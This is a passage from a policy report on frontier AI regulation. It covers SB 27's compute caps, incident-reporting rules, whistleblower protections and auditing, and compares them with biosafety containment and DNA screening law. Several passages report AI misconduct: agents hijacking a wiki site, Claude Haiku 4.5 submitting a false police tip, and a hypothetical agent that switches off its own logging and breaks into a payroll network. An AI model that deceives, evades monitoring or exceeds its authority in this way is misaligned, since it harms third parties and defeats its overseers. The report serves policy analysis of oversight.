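The same percentage cap can affect two rivals differently. A company that uses 20 of its 100 units for research could double its research without breaking the 40% cap, while its more research-heavy competitor would have to cut its research by a third. A proportional cap favours companies with many paying customers. It also gives every company a reason to classify borderline work as customer service. Mowshowitz reports that Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because of its proportional caps but supports other provisions.

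### Objections to SB 27, and the replies

The bill counts computing operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. Lifland and colleagues point out that a company could choose a method, and assign its chips to different tasks, to make its research share look small. Companies with a wide mix of chips would have the most room to do this. The bill requires independent verification of the monthly reports, but only from 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. Until then, the regulator would have no power to audit the figures itself. The attorney general could sue, but would have trouble proving a violation from numbers that the defendant had compiled by its own method. This is a serious flaw, though the legislature could fix it by prescribing one way of counting and starting verification earlier.

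The cap and the waiting period cover only models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so a company could avoid them by doing its research with smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues expect that a new model below the threshold may already outperform the older, larger models that the waiting period would permit, and they recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models. They also worry that a start-up could buy access to a new model on the day of its release, use it for AI research without any wait, and pass the results back to the large developer, with none of that computing counting towards the developer's cap.

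A developer might move its research staff or data centres out of California to avoid the bill. As Lifland and colleagues describe it, the bill defines a covered developer by its spending and training compute, so moving a data centre would not by itself take a company outside the law. Moving the whole company would be slow and costly, and it might still want to sell its models in the state. But California would have to show that it may regulate research done elsewhere, and the draft Great American AI Act could displace the bill altogether.

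The bill would not stop a developer in another country with no ties to California from devoting whatever share of its resources it liked to research, so rivals abroad might catch up. Becker replies that nobody wins a race by building a system that people "can neither understand nor control", Newsweek reports. This is persuasive if the danger is loss of control, because an uncontrolled system would also threaten the country that built it, but less so if the first country with much better AI gains a lasting military or economic advantage. Lifland and colleagues hope the bill would allow extra time, "quite optimistically, a year or so", for federal and international measures and safety research. If those measures never came, American developers would lose part of their lead without the agreement meant to justify the loss. The state could loosen the limits at the quarterly review, but an emergency-services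 office has little experience of judging how fast foreign laboratories are progressing.

Supporters of the bill also argue from competition, but among American companies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the bill's launch, said that developers know of basic safety practices but mostly do not follow them because none will risk falling behind (White, 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). If Adler is right, a limit that binds all five companies could let each slow down without losing ground to the others, which no company's voluntary promise can do.

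Some supporters' main doubt is whether the bill would take effect in time. Lifland's co-author Daniel gives a 50% chance that AI will surpass human AI researchers by May 2027, a month after the cap is due to start, and the other authors expect it later that year. Such forecasts are very uncertain, but the start date is ambitious in any case. Most California statutes take effect on 1 January of the following year, and an earlier start generally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. A CSIS analysis covering the period to June 2026 found that the most demanding state bills on frontier AI had failed, while modest ones close to industry practice became law. SB 27 is far from industry practice, although the attorney general sponsors it and some OpenAI employees personally support it.

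## Containment and screening duties in biotechnology

Biologists faced the problem of containment half a century before AI developers did. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another, and nobody knew what would happen if the result got out of the laboratory. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines for such work. Governments have since added rules on how laboratories are built, what they may do and who may buy synthetic DNA. (A treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, separately bans states from making biological weapons.)

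### Four levels of containment

Laboratories match their precautions to the danger of the work, using four biosafety levels. At level 1, scientists handle microbes that don't make healthy people ill, on an ordinary bench. Level 2 is for germs such as salmonella, which cause disease but rarely spread through the air in a laboratory. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and level 4 is for germs such as the Ebola virus. In the United States, the levels come from a federal advisory manual, which binds a laboratory only when a grant, permit or regulation requires compliance.

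The European Union's *Directive 2009/41/EC* makes a similar scale compulsory for work with genetically modified micro-organisms. It is in force, and member states must write it into national law. The user, meaning whoever is responsible for the work, first assesses what harm the organism could do and how severe and likely that harm would be. The assessment puts the work in one of four classes, from negligible to high risk, and each class requires the containment level of the same number. If the class is in doubt, the user must take the stricter precautions unless the authority agrees that the evidence justifies less strict ones.

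An annex lists the minimum barriers for each level. These are some of the ones for laboratories:

| Barrier | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted access | Not required | Required | Required | Required |
| Laboratory isolated from other rooms | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Air pressure lower than outside | Not required | Not required | Required, unless the organism does not spread by air | Required |
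| Filtered air | Not required | Not required | Outgoing air, with the same exception | Incoming and outgoing air |
| Entry through an airlock | Not required | Not required | Optional | Required |
| Treatment of waste water from sinks and showers | Not required | Not required | Optional | Required |

An inspector can check most of this on site with a pressure gauge. SB 53, by contrast, requires AI developers to describe precautions they choose themselves. The directive's fixed standards need not go out of date, because the duty to contain is in the articles while the barriers are in an annex that the European Commission can adapt to technical progress without a new directive.

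### Permission before the work starts

Users must notify the national authority before they first use any premises for this work. After that, class 1 work can go ahead without further notice, as long as the user keeps records. Class 2 work needs its own notification. It can start at once in premises already notified for class 2 or higher, and otherwise after 45 days if the authority raises no objection. Class 3 and class 4 work cannot start without the authority's written consent. The authority must decide within 45 days for premises already approved for that class of work and within 90 days for others.

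Suppose a university wants to modify a class 3 virus in a building it has so far used only for class 2 work. It submits its risk assessment, a description of the barriers and its waste plans, then waits up to 90 days for a decision. This period pauses whenever the authority asks for more information. If the scientists begin in the second week, before receiving a decision, the university has broken the law even if its laboratory is perfectly safe, and the authority can prove the breach from two dates alone.

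The authority must check that the user chose the right class for the work, and must organise inspections. It can impose conditions or a time limit, and can suspend or end the work. Users cannot keep that class or the containment measures secret. The main limit is that the directive covers only modified micro-organisms. Natural pathogens come under a separate directive on protecting workers and under national laws.

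### Grant conditions and criminal law in the United States

No single American law requires every laboratory that modifies micro-organisms to notify the government. The NIH Guidelines, which descend from the 1976 text, bind laboratories mainly through research funding. According to NIH's *Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules*, they apply to all work with such molecules (in practice, mostly genetic engineering) at any organisation that receives NIH support for this kind of research, including projects funded by others. Each organisation must have a biosafety committee that reviews the experiments, staff and facilities. An organisation that breaks the rules may lose its grants or have to get NIH's approval before each project. These penalties are a serious threat to a university with hundreds of NIH grants, but they don't affect a company that takes no NIH money.

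The select agent rules are law and bind everyone. They cover several dozen listed germs and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin. Laboratories that hold them must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or the Department of Agriculture, put their staff through FBI background checks and admit inspectors. The statutes set civil penalties of up to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for an organisation, before adjustment for inflation, and up to five years in prison for possessing a listed agent without registration. The rules do not cover unlisted germs, even if someone handles them carelessly.

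A laboratory can therefore fall outside both sets of rules, as one in Reedley, a small city in California, apparently did. A code-enforcement officer noticed a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse, and in 2023 officials searched the building. They found an unlicensed private laboratory with about a thousand mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of pathogens. The company had no NIH funding, so the Guidelines did not apply. The CDC reported no sign of select agents, though a congressional committee later criticised it for not testing the samples. Local officials had to rely largely on building and health codes. That October, federal prosecutors charged the operator with misbranding medical tests and making false statements, not with breaching biosafety rules.

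A duty to notify, like the European one, would have made failing to notify an offence, at least for work with modified organisms. Officials could then have acted on that failure without first finding out what was in the vials, although the duty would not have made a secretive operator come forward.

NIH now proposes to replace the Guidelines. Its draft, published in August 2026 and open for comment until 19 October, would cover natural pathogens, toxins and prions as well as modified organisms. It would also relax some duties. A biosafety committee must currently get NIH's approval before it lowers the containment level of any project, but the draft would keep this requirement only for first requests involving the two most dangerous groups of agents, according to a comparison from NIH (2026). The new policy would still be a condition of funding. For institutions without NIH money, NIH asks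 only for ideas on "encouraging voluntary compliance" in its *Request for Comment* (2026), so the policy would still not cover a laboratory like the one in Reedley.

### The escape at Pirbright

Binding rules can also fail, even at a licensed and inspected laboratory. On 3 August 2007 foot-and-mouth disease, which spreads fast among cattle, sheep and pigs, broke out on a farm in Surrey, in southern England. An epidemic six years earlier had led to the deaths of millions of animals. Raleigh (2007) reported in *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* that the virus was a laboratory strain and that all three occupants of the nearby Pirbright site had been working on it. They were the government-run Institute for Animal Health and two private companies, Merial and Stabilitech. British law put the virus in category 4, the most dangerous category of animal pathogen.

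The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, traced the escape to the drains in its final report, published on 7 September 2007. The airlocks and air filters could not stop virus leaving that way. Laboratories on the site disinfected their waste water, but some virus could survive, so a pipe carried the water to a plant for a second treatment. The pipe was old and leaked. The investigators thought it likely that live virus had seeped into the soil, that heavy rain in July had made matters worse, and that builders' lorries had then carried contaminated mud past the farm.

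Defra, the government department for the environment, food and farming, regulated the site. It licensed laboratories to work with category 4 pathogens and inspected them. A review chaired by the biologist Brian Spratt reported that Defra also paid for about 65% of the Institute for Animal Health's work, and warned that people could see this as a conflict of interest. A Defra inspector who closed the drains would have interrupted research and disease testing that the department depended on, and the department would probably have had to help pay for the repairs.

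Later reviews disagreed somewhat about how much that conflict mattered. Sir Bill Callaghan's (2007) review of the rules on animal pathogens examined Defra's double role. According to the Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report*, Merial had written letters about the state of the drains, and Callaghan was clear that an independent regulator such as HSE would have made sure the drains worked. Iain Anderson, who led another inquiry, described a wider failure. The same committee quotes him as saying that the Defra regulator "was doing his best with limited resources", and Farmers Weekly's *Poor facilities at Pirbright to blame for foot and mouth outbreak* reports that he blamed poor management and underfunding at a "shabby and dilapidated" laboratory.

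Callaghan's claim remains a judgement, because we cannot test what would have happened in 2007 under a different regulator. But the letters show that people on the site knew about the problem with the drains before the outbreak, so ignorance is a poor explanation. This supports Callaghan's view that the site lacked someone with both the power and the motive to order repairs. An independent regulator with too few inspectors might still have missed the problem.

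The government moved regulation of Pirbright from Defra to HSE after Callaghan's review, according to a news report archived by News Sniffer. HSE did not buy research from the site.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Containment rules apply to organisms a laboratory already has, while screening is meant to stop dangerous genetic material from reaching the wrong people. Scientists routinely order custom synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier that screens compares each order with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, known as sequences of concern. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. Eurofins Genomics' *US Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Compliance*, a supplier's notice to customers, also lists duties to report and store data.

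American policy on screening has changed direction several times. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a funding condition under President Biden. The White House released the resulting framework in April 2024. It required recipients of federal life-sciences money to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from companies that follow the screening rules. On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on biological research that told officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. Legis1 (2026), citing the Congressional Research Service, reports that they had still not done so in July 2026. ASPR, the federal preparedness agency, says on its official page, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, that a new framework will follow, so screening remains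 a funding condition on paper but has no settled text.

Even a fully working funding condition would bind federally funded buyers, not suppliers. A company that does not screen would lose those buyers but commit no offence, and privately funded buyers could still order from it.

Congress could close that gap. The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, a bill from the Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would require screening by every gene synthesis supplier that sells to American customers, with audits and adversarial tests of the screening, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. The advocacy group ARI suggests in its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that Congress clarify the government's authority over DNA synthesis under laws such as those behind the select agent rules.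 Congress had not made screening mandatory by 3 June 2026, when scientists, security experts and former White House officials called for a mandate in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

Suppliers have their own reason to want a mandate, because screening costs money and a company that does it voluntarily competes with others that don't. In Europe, national screening rules differ or do not exist. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), a regulation proposed on 16 December 2025, similarly argues that this raises compliance costs, leaves companies competing on unequal terms and weakens prevention.

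The proposed EU Biotech Act would make screening mandatory across the EU. White & Case's legal summary, *EU Biotech Act*, describes screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop synthesis machines. Suppliers would have to verify customers and their need for the product, and refuse and report suspicious orders. These duties are part of a much larger bill on the biotechnology industry, which would also give some new medicines an extra 12 months of protection from competitors. Ministers split over that extension in June 2026, according to Euronews' *Drug monopoly extension splits EU ministers in Biotech Act debate* (2026). On the same day, they reached a common position on a companion directive, but it does not contain the screening duties (Euronews, *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive*, 2026). The dispute over drug protection could therefore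 delay the largely unrelated screening rules.

In voluntary guidance issued in October 2024, the United Kingdom government asks suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and asks buyers to choose suppliers that do. The guidance sets no penalty for ignoring it.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

Gain-of-function research alters a pathogen in ways that could make it more harmful, for example to learn how a future epidemic might arise. A stricter American policy on this research was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump issued an order suspending federally funded work that might be dangerous and calling for a replacement policy within 120 days.

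The United States Government (2026) issued the replacement on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which it defines by two conditions. First, the research must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists treatment. Second, it must be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. Research that might meet the definition can receive funding only after a review establishes that it does not.

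The review starts with the scientist, who must state in writing whether the project might fall under the policy. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps weigh the risks and benefits and draws up a plan to limit the risks. A single national review body then advises the funding agency, ideally within 90 days. The review body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not covered. If a funded project turns out to be dangerous, the scientist must stop work immediately and report it within 24 hours.

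An institution that commits a violation can lose its current federal funding and be ineligible for more for up to five years. Agencies must also state in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. "Material" is a term from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly lies to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, so a false declaration could lead to a lawsuit as well as a lost grant.

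Scientists' reactions were mixed, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), and even some who favour tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion. The policy deliberately replaces a list of agents with a judgement about risk, which can catch organisms that nobody thought to list. But scientists must predict whether reviewers will see a "non-trivial likelihood" of harm, with five years' funding at stake, and some will probably drop useful work, including vaccine research, to be safe.

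The "independent third-party review body" also looks less independent than its name suggests. The funding agencies set it up, its members include officials, and it can only make recommendations to the agency that wants to fund the research. Members must have no conflicts of interest, which is some protection, but the final decision stays with the funder, much as it did at Pirbright. Reason (2025) notes that oversight from outside the funding department would need an act of Congress.

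Banning privately funded gain-of-function research would require legislation, and the policy itself acknowledges that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research would too. Institutions that receive federal life-sciences money must report such research to their main funding agency every year, even when someone else pays for it. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, though refusal may count against them if they later apply for funds. The policy does not cover purely computational work, including designing new agents by computer, unless a listed foreign entity is involved.

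The new system depends on further steps by the agencies. NIH told researchers in a 28 July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous would stay paused until it issued its own requirements. The policy set deadlines of 18 October for the review body and 17 November for guidance to institutions.

### Mirror life

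Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has yet made, would consist of the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, as well as the natural predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. They did not trust any form of containment for these bacteria, and argued that nobody should create them, even with built-in biological safeguards, unless strong evidence emerged that they would be safe.

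The scientists proposed that governments should not permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and that funders should refuse to pay for it. The American policy of July 2026 adopts the second proposal for federal money. A footnote lists the "creation of mirror organisms" among the outcomes that make research dangerous, but does not mention mirror-image molecules on their own, which drug researchers study because the body breaks them down slowly. A private laboratory that tried to build a mirror bacterium with its own money would not breach the policy.

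## Incident reports and protection for whistleblowers

Outsiders can detect a laboratory's safety failures more easily than an AI agent's misbehaviour. An inspector can check the laboratory's air filters, and vets soon see sick cattle when an animal virus escapes. When an AI agent misbehaves, most of the evidence is in its developer's logs, and the victim may never learn whose agent was responsible. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*). By early October 2026, the company had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to "misaligned agent activity".

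An attorney general cannot act on a breach that only the company knows about, so legislators have required developers to report certain incidents. They have also protected some of the employees who speak up when a developer fails to report.

### What developers must report, and how fast

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident in its final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025):

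- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

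New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same four categories of incident. The EU's Code of Practice sorts incidents by the type of harm, as Kodama and Chen explain. The draft Great American AI Act does not require actual harm, but it leaves out deception of the developer, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
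|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force |
| RAISE Act | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | The European AI Office | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | In force for companies that signed it |
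| Draft Great American AI Act | The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation | 15 days | Discussion draft |

All three American texts shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In California and New York, that urgent report goes to an authority appropriate to the incident, such as the police.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York's 72-hour deadline can start running earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so a company cannot gain time there by delaying its decision on whether one did.

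A Californian report need only give the date, a plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. Later additions are optional. The European Code requires an update at least every four weeks while the incident remains unresolved and, within 60 days of its resolution, a final report that analyses the root cause. European officials should therefore learn the cause of an incident, which a Californian report may not give.

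The public will learn much less than officials. California and New York both exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, though officials may share them with other parts of government. Each state will publish a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated information, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a detailed summary would often reveal which company it described, and officials may publish very little as a result.

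### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer uses an unreleased frontier model to maintain its software. On 1 March the model switches off part of the logging of its actions, breaks into a payroll company's network and copies staff records to use in its task. Nobody is hurt, but the payroll company spends $2 million on repairs. The developer finds traces of the break-in on 20 March.

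In California the developer probably would not have to report the episode. The agent did not steal any model weights, the loss of control injured nobody, and $2 million is far below the $1 billion in the definition of catastrophic risk. The closest reportable category is deception, because the agent disabled its own monitoring during real work. But the developer would have to report that only if it demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and the developer makes that judgement first. New York's shorter deadline would make no difference, because New York uses the same definition.

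Under the European Code, the break-in looks like a serious cybersecurity breach, which the developer would have to report by 25 March. The developer might still avoid reporting it by deciding that the breach was not serious. It might also argue that the duty did not yet apply, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market".

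The draft federal act would probably require a report by 4 April, because a loss of control would count as an incident even if it hurt nobody. But if the agent had switched off the logging and then stayed inside the developer's own network, the episode could go unreported because the act omits deception.

### The false police tip

Deadlines that run from discovery do not help when a company is slow to discover an incident. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police tip form. The model submitted a tip claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched "the description", although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia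 Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive but had not ruled out submitting forms.

According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September and disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The tip had been flagged as spam and did not reach investigators. Philadelphia police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

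The tip probably did not meet any of the four definitions, since it injured nobody and was far from catastrophic. Even if it had qualified, Anthropic could have met California's deadline. The company took 72 days to find the tip and 11 more to disclose it, and only those 11 days would have counted toward the deadline. New York's deadline would have expired on 1 October. Laws that require reporting also need to require monitoring, because otherwise companies that rarely check their logs will have little to report.

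### What aviation gives up to learn about errors

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots to report their errors. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them, began collecting the reports. NASA removes names from the reports and publishes warnings about the hazards they describe. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has since received more than two million reports.

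The FAA generally may not use these reports to penalise anyone. If it learns of a violation some other way, it will still waive the penalty for a pilot who reported it within ten days, provided the violation was inadvertent and the pilot had a clean record for the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Airlines must separately notify federal investigators of accidents immediately.

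The FAA lets some careless pilots go unpunished in return for learning about mistakes that would otherwise go unreported. This exchange makes sense for near misses because they are common, easy to hide, and may be followed by a fatal accident.

AI law has no equivalent. SB 53 keeps incident reports from the public, but it does not stop the attorney general from using one as evidence that a company broke its own safety framework. A cautious company lawyer will therefore read the definition of an incident narrowly. Most near misses fall outside that definition anyway.

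Copying the aviation rules directly would be a mistake, though. A pilot can misread an altitude in a few seconds by honest error, whereas a company that leaves its agents unmonitored may have decided months earlier to save money or time. A waiver would let that company avoid penalties by reporting promptly. Legislators could protect individual engineers who report near misses and keep penalties for companies whose models cause harm. Anonymity would still be harder to achieve than in aviation, where a person filing a report may be one of hundreds of thousands of pilots.

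### Whom the law protects for speaking up

Employees may know about a problem long before any incident. Months before the Hugging Face attack, two people at OpenAI warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a 29 October letter from 20 House Democrats that cites *The New York Times*. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

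SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent them from telling the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, or punish them for doing so. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe the information reveals a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the disclosures every quarter with officers and directors who are not accused in them.

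An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and needs to show only that the disclosure more likely than not contributed to the retaliation. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons independent of the disclosure. A judge can grant a temporary order while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The company may have to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

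The main complaint about SB 53's whistleblower protections is that too few people qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records amendments made on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed the bill. The vetoed SB 1047 would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk. Under SB 53, even a permanent engineer does not qualify if risk is not part of the job.

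"Illusion" is too strong, however, because an older section of California's Labor Code protects all employees who report lawbreaking to the government or a manager. Kodama and Chen point out that a company breaks the law when it violates its own published framework. Suppose an engineer who maintains computing clusters notices that someone has switched off the monitoring of a powerful agent. The engineer can safely report this if the framework promised such monitoring. Otherwise, the company has probably broken no law, and neither statute protects the engineer.

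### Dangers that break no law

That gap matters in AI because few rules govern how companies develop models. Bullock argues that legal work on frontier models could create serious risks to national security and public safety, and that the government should hear about them.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which the Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would close much of the gap. It would protect people who tell the government about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken the law and the danger is smaller than SB 53's catastrophic risk. It would cover contractors as well as employees, whatever their role. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, go to federal court if the department took too long, and win reinstatement and double back pay. Bullock, who calls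 the bill the "gold standard", was still urging Congress to adopt its approach in July 2026.

The draft Great American AI Act would protect only those who report violations of federal law. Bullock thinks this would add little, because California and other states already protect such reports. He notes, however, that Trahan's office has signalled that it is willing to change the provision. New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

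Researchers disagree widely about how dangerous current models are, so protecting reports of dangers that break no law might lead a worried employee to disclose trade secrets or security details over a risk that most colleagues consider remote. Grassley's bill limits the harm by protecting disclosures to the government and within the company, but not to the public. A mistaken report would then mostly waste officials' time, which seems acceptable in exchange for earlier warning of a real danger.

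### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had parted ways with three employees who had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", as reported in CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, were safety researchers. OpenAI later called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

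The fired researchers accuse OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports Korbak's account that the stated reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak was the company's technical contact for that investigation and said that talking to METR was part of the job. According to the researchers' letter, Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

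Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The three researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that at least some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI has given few details, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

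Even if the researchers' account is right, the law probably did not protect what they told METR or Redwood. As safety researchers, they may well have been covered employees under SB 53, but the act protects disclosures to officials or within the company, not to outside organizations like METR and Redwood. The older Labor Code section has the same limit. Grassley's bill would not have helped unless they had also gone to the government.

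SB 53 could help the researchers if they had also raised a protected concern inside OpenAI and could show that doing so contributed to their dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway for mishandling information.

Bullock, quoted by Nolan, doubts that the law should protect disclosures to private safety organisations. That doubt is reasonable, because anyone can found such an organisation and the law could not hold all of them to secrecy. But outside evaluators are useful only if employees can speak to them frankly, and OpenAI's staff now have reason to be careful even with an evaluator the company invited. Legislators could protect disclosures to evaluators that the state has approved and bound to confidentiality. This would have covered Korbak's conversations with METR only if the state had approved METR, and no American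 law yet provides for such approval.

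## Auditors and inspectors inside companies

METR could examine the Hugging Face attack only because OpenAI invited it. Legislators in Illinois, California and Washington want outsiders to examine AI developers regularly, whether or not the companies welcome it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes such an audit as one in which a third party with deep, secure access to non-public information verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. In September 2026, more than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

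### What an audit consists of

An auditor compares what a company does with a standard, so the standard determines what the audit can find. A compliance audit checks whether the company kept the promises in its own safety framework, while an assessment of adequacy checks whether those promises are good enough. Because xAI's framework is short and general, a compliance audit could find no violations and still reveal little about xAI's precautions.

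An auditor needs to read a company's logs, interview its engineers and spend time with the unreleased model to find out whether the company's published documents are true. The auditor must also be able to understand the logs, and many people with that skill work for the companies they would audit.

An auditor whom the company chooses, pays and can replace has a reason to be lenient. Managers can learn from a confidential audit report, but an attorney general can't act on one that never leaves the company. The law also has to specify what happens after a bad finding, because otherwise the developer can ignore it.

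### Four American designs

Illinois's SB 315, which requires yearly audits, leaves most of these choices to the developer. Bullock explains that the audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence". AI auditors have barely begun to work out what such phrases mean, a task financial auditors have had a century to do, and the law gives no state agency explicit power to specify the details. Bullock expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He thinks only the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident would deter a company from hiring an auditor that approves everything.

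California has started with auditors. SB 813, which Newsom signed in September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must do this by 1 January 2028, and working groups will help it identify standards, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a record of the bill and its earlier versions. Newsom's order of 18 September (State of California) requires the application criteria to be published earlier, by 1 May 2027. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors.

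SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The first version was much stronger, because it let private bodies certify AI models and withdraw the certificate from a model that fell short. The final law drops the certificates but still has the state approve the auditors. IVOs must report to the legislature each year. Until another law requires developers to admit them, they will depend on invitations, as METR did.

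The federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would require every large developer to retain at least one IVO licensed by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The IVO would continually assess whether the developer's framework reduces catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. According to *Frequently Asked Questions*, from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, the draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, which now receives $15 million. State attorneys general could choose to receive the non-public findings and share in enforcement.

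Obernolte turned part of the draft into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, and introduced it on 23 July 2026 with Trahan among the cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill will lapse when the next Congress begins on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moves IVO licensing from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and splits the audit in two.

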